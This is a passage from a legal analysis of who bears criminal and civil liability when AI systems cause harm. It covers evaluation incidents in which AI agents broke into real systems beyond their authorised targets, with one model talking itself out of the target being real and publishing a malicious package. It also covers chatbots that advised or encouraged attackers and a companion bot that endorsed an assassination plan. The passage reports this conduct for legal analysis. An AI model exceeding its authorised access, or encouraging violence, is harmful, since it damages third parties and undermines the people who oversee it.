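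Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes smaller incidents. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude was told that there was no internet access and that everything was a simulation. There was internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment.

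The three models involved reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but the company is judging itself, and its description does not fit Opus 4.7 very well.

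In both companies' tests, the models were supposed to attack one target and attacked another. This resembles the case of the wrong Mrs Allen, except that the companies had permission to break into the practice targets. If a model breaks into somebody else's computer instead, the company has no criminal intention that could transfer to the actual victim.

Prosecutors would therefore need to show guilt in how the companies ran the tests. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that switching off safeguards on a model that is good at hacking and can reach outside networks could be reckless enough for liability under section 1030(a)(5)(B). They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

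The section's wording weakens their theory. The section applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. The access must therefore be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage, and there is no evidence in OpenAI's account that anybody there intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

The cited precedents do not fill the gap, because both involve unintended damage after intended access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers. He meant it to enter computers he had no right to use, but did not expect so much damage. In a 2021 civil case, owners sued Porsche over a remote software update that the company sent intentionally but that caused unintended damage. A court could extend the statute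 to OpenAI only by finding the intention elsewhere, perhaps in the agents' own conduct.

English law presents the same obstacle. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where someone recklessly or negligently releases a system that can cause such harm.

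Even if recklessness were enough, someone would need to have seen the risk. Some facts suggest that someone did. In late May, an internal team noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet, and in July the company resumed testing after an outage the agents had caused. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. If so, the people who saw the warning signs may not have been the ones who decided to carry on, and recklessness normally requires the same person to do both.

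The safeguards could help either side. OpenAI built the test environment to keep the models off the internet, so it knew containment mattered and took steps to achieve it. But it left its monitoring of the models' reasoning off for these tests, and says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not learn of the breach for a week. This is good evidence of carelessness, but it proves recklessness only if the people responsible realised what might happen without the monitoring.

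Anthropic's case looks like an unforeseen crime, since the staff who set up the tests believed the models were offline. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access and switched off safeguards in a test to measure the model's full ability, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The test's designers can't say they thought the model was offline, although they may have had good reasons to think the risk acceptable.

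The lawsuits so far are civil. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and accuses the company of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Senator Josh Hawley had already called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), though he did not have to prove what anybody knew to use the word.

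In June, before either company's disclosure, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies may now face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. But an executive order can only change which cases prosecutors pursue, not a statute's requirement that the offender acted intentionally.

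The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* gives a simpler account, in which someone set a goal, deployed a system to reach it, and a crime followed. This fairly describes who caused the harm, but it would also make a criminal of the user in Krook's pyramid scheme example, who only asked for money.

### Whom people blame

Many people would still put some of the blame on that user, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). The paper reports five online experiments with British and American participants, about 50 in the first and 160 in each of the others. Each participant read a version of the same story, in which hacked accounts at a fictional bank led to losses of millions of dollars. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the harm, how much it was to blame and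 how able it was to foresee the harm. They also said how likely the harm would have been without that party.

In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. The second experiment varied how much Brown decided. In the third, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The fourth added the company that developed the AI. The table gives the average blame in the second, third and fourth experiments.

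| What happened | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| Brown only spoke of his political plans, and the AI chose both goal and means | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| The AI ordered Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | not mentioned |
| The AI told Brown to make money and he chose hacking | 94 | 26 | not mentioned |
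| Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite worrying test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asked for money, the AI chose hacking, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants' judgments partly followed the law. They blamed Brown far more when he ordered the crime than when he left the means open. They also held humans to a higher standard than AI. Brown got 87 points of blame for ordering the hacking, while the AI got 57 when the roles were swapped and it gave the same order. Brown got 94 for choosing to hack the bank himself, and the AI got 74 for the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

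The effect of mentioning a developer is less clear. When the AI chose the means, Brown's blame was 50 without a careless developer in the story and 36 with one. The two scores come from different groups of participants, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The version with the developer also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which one would expect to increase his blame. When Brown had ordered the hacking, mentioning the developer made almost no difference to his blame.

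The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had ordered the hacking, he received 93 points of blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50. When he had only asked for money, he received 28, the language model 70 and the tool 79. He had received 50 for the same conduct in the second experiment, so a defence lawyer might want to explain to the jury how an agent works.

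These results help predict trials, because juries decide what a defendant intended and, in England, whether he was dishonest by the standards of ordinary people. Carro and Lagnado also point out that legal judgments about causation often rely on common sense. But the participants had no judge to direct them, did not discuss the case with anyone, and were told as fact that the AI had acted "autonomously", a point the two sides in a real trial would probably dispute.

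The ratings also can't establish what the law is or should be. Carro and Lagnado see their findings as evidence against a "responsibility gap", since people still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. But people can blame someone who has committed no offence. In the version where Brown had only told an AI about his political ambitions, participants gave him 49 points, though a court would have to acquit him on those facts.

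## When a model gives advice and the user commits the crime

A user who asks a model for advice and then commits a crime himself is the principal offender. The model cannot be his accessory, because it cannot have the mental element. A prosecutor who wants to hold anyone else responsible has to find a guilty person at the company behind the model, or a rule that makes the company itself guilty. Florida prosecutors have been investigating OpenAI on this basis since April 2026 over a mass shooting.

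### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026) reports his claim that the chatbot advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on when and where the most people would be on campus. Authorities also say it told him what makes an attack attract more media attention.

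Uthmeier said his office would charge a human with murder for giving those answers. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) quotes his reasoning that under Florida's statute, anyone who helps commit a crime is also a principal, so the chatbot would be a principal in first-degree murder if it were a person. In most other places, a person who gave the same help would be an accessory.

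OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible. A spokesperson said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The company also said it had identified Ikner's account after the shooting and passed the information to the police.

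The Florida Attorney General's Office has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials since March 2024 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). It also demanded organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for handling dangerous conversations. But the published list includes no request for records showing whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed Ikner's account before the shooting, which may turn out to be the most important fact in the case.

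### The trial and the lawsuits

The latest reports on the investigation, from September, mention no charges. Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, reports that the investigation was still under way and that Uthmeier also wanted new laws. Ikner's trial, once due to start in October 2026, will not begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Prosecutors would not have to wait for his conviction to prosecute OpenAI as an accessory, but they would have to prove that someone committed the murders.

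The civil cases have moved faster. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May for negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In August a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Another injured student has sued the university's trustees (Boettcher, 2026, *FSU shooting victim files lawsuit against university's board of trustees*).

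Florida filed its own civil suit on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Uthmeier filed a further request to stop development at OpenAI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

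The state can therefore accuse OpenAI in civil court of aiding and abetting while it is still deciding whether it can bring that charge in criminal court. A win in the civil case would not settle the criminal question, because civil claims have a lower standard of proof and some require only negligence.

### If the chatbot were a person

Uthmeier's comparison works fairly well for the conduct, since advice can count as help and very little help is enough. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), Brown objects that Ikner could have found all the information with a basic internet search. That may make the chatbot less important, but an accessory's help does not have to be necessary to the crime.

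Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper's words caused or assisted the crime. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence that Ikner used the answers. Joshi's lawyers say that Ikner asked about the busiest times at the student union, and the attack took place near there just before lunch on a weekday. If he used the answer to choose the time, it assisted him.

The mental element is much harder to prove. The same instruction requires a conscious intent that the criminal act be done, and the answers alone do not establish that. A receptionist who tells a student that the union is busiest at lunchtime is not an accessory to murder if she thinks he wants to avoid the queue. Uthmeier must be assuming that anybody who saw all of Ikner's questions would have understood his plan and wanted to help, or at least that a jury could infer this.

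The civil complaint makes a weaker allegation. In LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Joshi's lawyers argue that ChatGPT, and therefore OpenAI, "should have realized" where the combination of questions would lead, and that ChatGPT either failed to recognize how the questions were connected or was never designed to do so. These are arguments about negligence, since a human adviser who missed the connection would have been careless but would not have intended anyone's death.

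### What the chat log would have to show

Whether a human in the chatbot's place would have been guilty depends on what the user had told him before he answered. The table assumes that the user then carries out the shooting with the help of the answers.

| What the log shows | Whether a human who gave the answers would be an accessory |
|---|---|
| The questions are weeks apart, among ordinary ones, and the user never mentions a plan | No. He does not know that he is helping with a crime. |
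| Questions about guns, past shootings and crowded places come together, and the human becomes suspicious | Florida: only if he intends the shooting to happen. England: only if he intends to help with it. Germany: only if the risk he recognises is very high. |
| The user says that he is going to shoot people, and the human then answers | Florida: yes, if the jury infers that he intended the shooting to happen. England: yes, if he intends to help. Germany: yes. |
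| The user describes his plan, and the human improves it because he wants it to succeed | Yes, in all three. |

In the exchanges that Brown and Martin describe, Ikner never announces a plan. But more than 200 AI messages are in evidence in his case, and the full record may look worse. He asked what would follow a mass shooting at Florida State. Brown replies that a student afraid of such a shooting might ask the same thing.

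The log would also have to include the time of each question Ikner asked. Engadget's *OpenAI sued by spouse of FSU shooting victim* reports Joshi's claim that the conversations took place over months, and particularly in the days before the attack. They covered homework, exercise, relationships and depression. ChatGPT suggested a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline. A friend who had heard these conversations would probably remember them when a question about guns came up, but Brown points out that ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier ones.

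Uthmeier's test therefore doesn't specify how much of the history his imaginary person has read. If he has read only the question about lunchtime, he is in the same position as the receptionist. If he has read months of messages in one sitting, he may have more information than the model had when it answered, which would make the comparison unfair to OpenAI.

Even a log in which the user states his plan would not be enough to convict anyone for the model's answers. It might prove that a person who gave the same answers would have been guilty, but a court cannot attribute a hypothetical person's knowledge to a real company. Prosecutors would still need to identify someone at OpenAI who had that knowledge.

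### From the model to the company

In 1999, Florida state prosecutors charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over a plane crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges two years later, when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste. That case involved work by SabreTech's own employees, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have taken part in Ikner's conversations.

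American federal courts hold companies responsible for their employees' crimes under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). In the leading case, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad manager had arranged illegal rebates for companies that shipped sugar. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld its conviction because the manager had authority over freight rates and had used it for the company's benefit. Federal courts now apply the doctrine to employees at any level if they commit the crime in the course of their work and at least partly to benefit the company.

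This rule transfers an employee's guilt to the employer, so a prosecutor would have to find an OpenAI employee who helped with the shooting and had the necessary intent. It isn't enough that ChatGPT is meant to answer users' questions and that OpenAI benefits when it does. ChatGPT is neither an employee nor guilty, and the engineers who trained it are employees but did not know about Ikner.

State law may set a stricter test for convicting a company. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is generally guilty of a serious traditional crime, such as murder, only if its board or a senior manager authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated it. A prosecutor who found one guilty engineer would still have to show what the managers knew.

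English law traditionally required guilt even higher up in the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the manager had not noticed that the reduced packets had run out. Tesco escaped conviction because a branch manager was not part of the company's "directing mind and will". This identification rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose directors are more likely to be personally involved.

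Parliament relaxed the rule for fraud and other economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Lords debated in February 2026, would extend this rule to all offences. It would not cover a shooting in April 2025, because new criminal liability of this kind does not apply to earlier conduct. In any later case, the prosecution would still have to prove that a senior manager had committed the offence, perhaps as an accessory.

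A court could also combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at once by using several cheques, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeal court approved. This doctrine, called collective knowledge, stops a company from escaping liability by dividing information among departments.

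But the bank's employees had seen the customer's transactions. If nobody at OpenAI had read Ikner's messages, combining its employees' knowledge would produce no knowledge of his plan. The company had the messages on its servers, but that doesn't mean it knew what they said. Collective knowledge also does not establish intent. Many American courts are reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining the states of mind of several innocent people, and English courts rejected a similar approach in the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people.

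Parliament later created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which does not require a guilty individual. The prosecution must prove that the organisation's gross breach of a duty of care caused the death, and that the way senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of that breach. This offence would fit a case about a badly run safety team better than a charge of helping with murder would. OpenAI could still argue that the gunman's free decision, rather than its safety policy, caused the deaths.

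### Flagged accounts and earlier warnings

In February 2026, a gunwoman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her account, and employees who saw her conversations were worried enough to consider calling the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited by Michigan Public. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

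A victim's family alleges that OpenAI had specific knowledge of the attacker's plan. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the company says that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. If employees did understand that she was planning an attack, a court could ask whether they were senior enough to satisfy the English rule. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, it could also combine what different teams knew, for example if one employee had read her messages and another had noticed that she was back with a new account.

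Even so, knowledge alone does not make someone an accessory. Banning her did not help her commit the crime, and failing to call the police does not normally count as assistance unless there is a legal duty to act. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if an employee had understood the plan and deliberately kept her account open to retain a paying customer. An English jury might infer an intention to help from that, but a Florida jury would still have to find that the employee intended the attack to happen.

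General warnings are less useful to a prosecutor who wants to prove complicity. Uthmeier says he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and suggests that people should be held accountable if they knew such things might happen and put profit first. The prosecution of FedEx shows how hard complicity is to prove. American prosecutors charged the company in 2014 with helping illegal online pharmacies distribute drugs. They said that the authorities had repeatedly warned FedEx and that it had kept delivering for pharmacies whose owners it knew had been arrested. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Just Security reports that prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge questioned whether they could prove knowledge and intent.

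In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the US Supreme Court also refused to treat general services as culpable help merely because terrorists had used them. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. On the facts so far, OpenAI knew far less about Ikner than FedEx allegedly knew about the pharmacies.

Instead of alleging complicity, prosecutors might do better to accuse the company of causing the deaths recklessly, or with the gross carelessness that manslaughter can require. Just Security discusses two examples. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted it. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller over a fatal attack by her dogs. Her conduct was hard to defend because she had ignored the warning of about thirty earlier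 incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control. But the gunman, unlike a fuel tank or a dog, freely decided to kill, and OpenAI would argue that his decision breaks the link between its product and the deaths.

Earlier misuse would at least help to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. In January 2025, three months before the Florida shooting, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives, according to Security Management. Joshi's statement that it had "happened before" may be true in a general sense, but one bombing is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT would help with a shooting.

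### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

A later experiment gives much better evidence of that risk. Between November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They included hints about the user's motives, such as racist remarks, so the chatbots had more evidence of intent than neutral questions would have given them.

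On average, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of their responses. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of theirs on average.

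Some responses went beyond giving information. DeepSeek ended its advice on rifles by wishing the user happy shooting. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times and told one user to use a gun on the head of a health insurance company. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* notes that the tester had not asked for a method. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

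The rates do not show whether a court would treat each answer as criminal assistance, or how often chatbots help real attackers, who may reveal less about their motives than the testers did. But the differences between products undermine any claim that a chatbot cannot recognise these situations. If Claude usually refused, its competitors could probably have made their products refuse more often too.

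The researchers ran their tests more than six months after the Florida shooting, so their findings cannot show what OpenAI knew in April 2025. In a future case, a prosecutor could ask what managers did after reading the findings.

In a larger test, described in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026), the London charity Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the material.

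These rates look better than those in the ten-chatbot test, but the tests are too different to show that models have improved. The charity included models with their safeguards removed, which raised the rate of help. It also asked single questions, so it did not test for the failure Joshi's lawyers allege, that the model missed a plan emerging over a long conversation. The finding about web searches weakens OpenAI's defence as a general argument, but it does not prove that Ikner received anything he could not have found elsewhere.

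### An adviser or a reference work

Brown defends OpenAI by arguing, in essence, that ChatGPT was a reference work. People ask how guns work because they hunt, want to protect themselves or are curious. Someone studying media coverage or trying to prevent shootings may need to know which attacks attract attention. A library that lends a book on firearms has not advised the reader to shoot anyone, and the reader alone decides how to use the book. Brown also warns that if companies can be liable for murder because a murderer used their chatbot, they will report large numbers of innocent people to the police.

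Joshi's lawyers see ChatGPT as an adviser. They say it talked to Ikner for months about his life, identified the guns he had and explained how to use them. A book cannot do that or take account of what a reader has just told it. A chatbot often can, and users may trust its answers more because they seem to address their own situation. When Character.AI told a user to use a gun, it was giving advice, not just information.

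Brown is more persuasive about the questions that have an obvious innocent use, especially if Ikner asked them weeks apart. Her argument would be much weaker if the log showed that he explained why he was asking. A librarian who keeps fetching books after a reader says he is going to kill someone can no longer claim that she was only providing an ordinary service. OpenAI could still make that claim if none of its employees knew what Ikner had written.

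## When a model deceives or persuades a person into causing harm

In the cases discussed so far, a person told a model what to do or asked it for advice. A model can also lead a person to cause harm. It may convince a student that he is working for a bank, agree with a sick man that his neighbour is poisoning him, or talk somebody into a crime he had never considered. The person then carries out the harmful act, but he may be an instrument rather than an offender.

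The table shows how English and German law would generally treat four such people. The last column assumes that another human deliberately used the model to influence them.

| The person who does the harm | Is he or she a principal offender? | The human who used the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived about the facts: a student collects pensioners' bank cards, believing that their bank sent him | No, because he does not know that he is helping to cheat them | Principal offender |
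| Deluded or ill: a man attacks his neighbour because he believes she is poisoning him | Usually yes, though his illness may reduce the offence or the sentence. No, if he is legally insane | Principal offender if the attacker is insane. Otherwise an accessory in England, and possibly a principal offender in Germany |
| Persuaded, but decides freely: a man burns down a rival's shop because he now thinks it will pay | Yes | Accessory in England, instigator in Germany |
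| Harms only herself: a woman takes an overdose | No, because suicide is not a crime | May have killed her, if he deceived her about what she was taking or exploited an illness that took away her free choice |

Insanity is a narrow defence in England. The accused must have had a disease of the mind that kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. A man who kills a neighbour he thinks is poisoning him usually knows what he is doing and that it is wrong. If his illness substantially impaired his judgment or self-control, he may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder, but he remains the principal offender. If someone else exploited his delusion, German courts can convict that person as a second principal offender, as they did in the Cat King case.

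### When no human intended the influence

Suppose a model rings a widow, poses as her bank and gets her to transfer £20,000. If a fraudster told it to do this, he is plainly the principal offender, because he knows the caller is not her bank and he is using her mistake to take her money.

Now suppose a companion chatbot agrees with a lonely man that his sister is stealing from him, and he attacks her. The chatbot may have misled him as badly as the other model misled the widow. But nobody at the company knows that he or his sister exists. Its engineers trained the chatbot to be agreeable to everyone, and in this conversation that meant agreeing with a delusion. Nobody knowingly exploits the man's error, so there is no indirect perpetrator.

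A company may know that some of its users are ill without knowing which ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Given this estimate, the company would find it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable, but it still doesn't control what any one of those people does next.

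Lawyers for the injured therefore usually turn to negligence or product liability, neither of which requires proof that anyone intended the harm. To prove negligence, they have to show that the company owed somebody a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In strict product liability, they have to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

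Product liability law used to be hard to apply to software. As Gervais and Nay explain, American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so an injured person had to prove negligence and trace it to a specific human error. In recent AI cases, courts have begun to consider a system's design and its foreseeable use.

### The man who wanted to kill the Queen

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports more than 5,000 messages between them.

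Some of Sarai's replies were encouraging. According to Krook, the chatbot answered "I'm impressed" when Chail said he was an assassin, and it called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". Krook reasons that a human who wrote such messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since very little encouragement is enough. That human would also have had to intend to encourage the attack.

But *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) shows that Chail formed his plan before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for jobs with the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get closer to the royal family. He later looked for a gun on the dark web. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

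Three psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's mental state. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day, and that his belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. The psychosis had begun in September at the earliest. The idea of killing the Queen was older and was not itself a product of illness, so Chail's responsibility was still significant. Chail had pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to having an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill. Hilliard reduced the sentence for each offence because of Chail's mental disorder and imposed nine years in custody, with a further five on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

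Two of the psychiatrists gave evidence about the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given him. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard recorded both opinions but made no finding that the chatbot's encouragement was a cause of the crime. Krook writes that he did make such a finding, and Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* also presents the psychiatric evidence as accepted by the judge.

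Hilliard's clearest finding about the chatbot's influence was that it helped to end the attack. On 11 December, Sarai had told Chail that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he remembered this and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that explanation in his conclusions.

Chail alone was guilty because he formed the plan, knew whom he intended to shoot and took every step himself. The chatbot could not have the mental state required of an accessory. The sentencing remarks contain no evidence that anyone at the company behind Replika had read the conversation or wanted the Queen dead.

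If a human enemy of the Queen had been typing Sarai's replies, an English court could have convicted that person as an accessory. In Germany, the enemy could not have been an instigator, because Chail had already decided to kill her, but might have been guilty of strengthening that decision. To convict the enemy as a principal offender, a prosecutor would have had to show that the enemy used Chail's delusion to take control of events. The Cat King case gives some support for such a conviction, but the woman in that case had invented the delusion and come up with the idea of the murder.

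### Voluntary self-harm

A person who freely chooses to harm herself can also break the link between someone else's conduct and the harm. The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, decided in 2007. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself, stopped breathing and died. Kennedy was convicted of manslaughter, and two appeals failed. The second was in 2005, after a referral by the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

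The House of Lords then quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. The judges had to decide when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if somebody else freely takes it and dies. They answered, as quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." Kennedy had committed a crime by supplying the heroin, but Bosque had decided to inject it.

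The same reasoning would protect a human adviser whose careless remarks preceded an adult's free and informed decision to die, but not someone who deliberately encouraged the suicide. The Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. Prosecutors don't have to prove who caused the death, but they again need a human defendant with a guilty mind.

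The answer in *Kennedy* is also limited to fully informed and responsible adults. Casemine's *Establishing Personal Autonomy in Unlawful Act Manslaughter* stresses that the decision assumed no duress, deception or mistake. The answer therefore does not cover a child, or a person who takes poison because a model has told her it is harmless, and it may not cover a person in the middle of a psychotic episode. German law limits its rule in a similar way, and the woman in the Sirius case fell outside that rule because she did not understand that she would die.

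English courts have convicted someone who exploited such a weakness without intending a death. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic chemical as slimming pills, and a young woman with an eating disorder died after taking them. The jury had to consider whether she had freely chosen to take the pills, and the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter in 2021. Prosecutors could try a similar argument against a chatbot company if a vulnerable user died, but they would have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death and exceptionally bad negligence. Rebelo's case would help them because he, too, had no particular victim in mind. But he knew that he was selling something poisonous, whereas most conversations with a chatbot are harmless.

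### The suits over suicides and delusions

American families have so far relied on civil claims. Several of the dead were children. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, into an emotional and sexualised relationship that led to his suicide in Florida in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Gervais and Nay note that the court refused to certify an immediate appeal that July.

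The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective, but it is important because it gave other families a way around the old rule that software is not a product.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

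OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

That defence resembles the history in Chail's case, but it may count for less in a civil claim. In a California negligence case, it can be enough that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. A chatbot that made an existing danger much worse could meet that test. Either side could cite the 100 warnings, as evidence that the safeguards worked or that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation.

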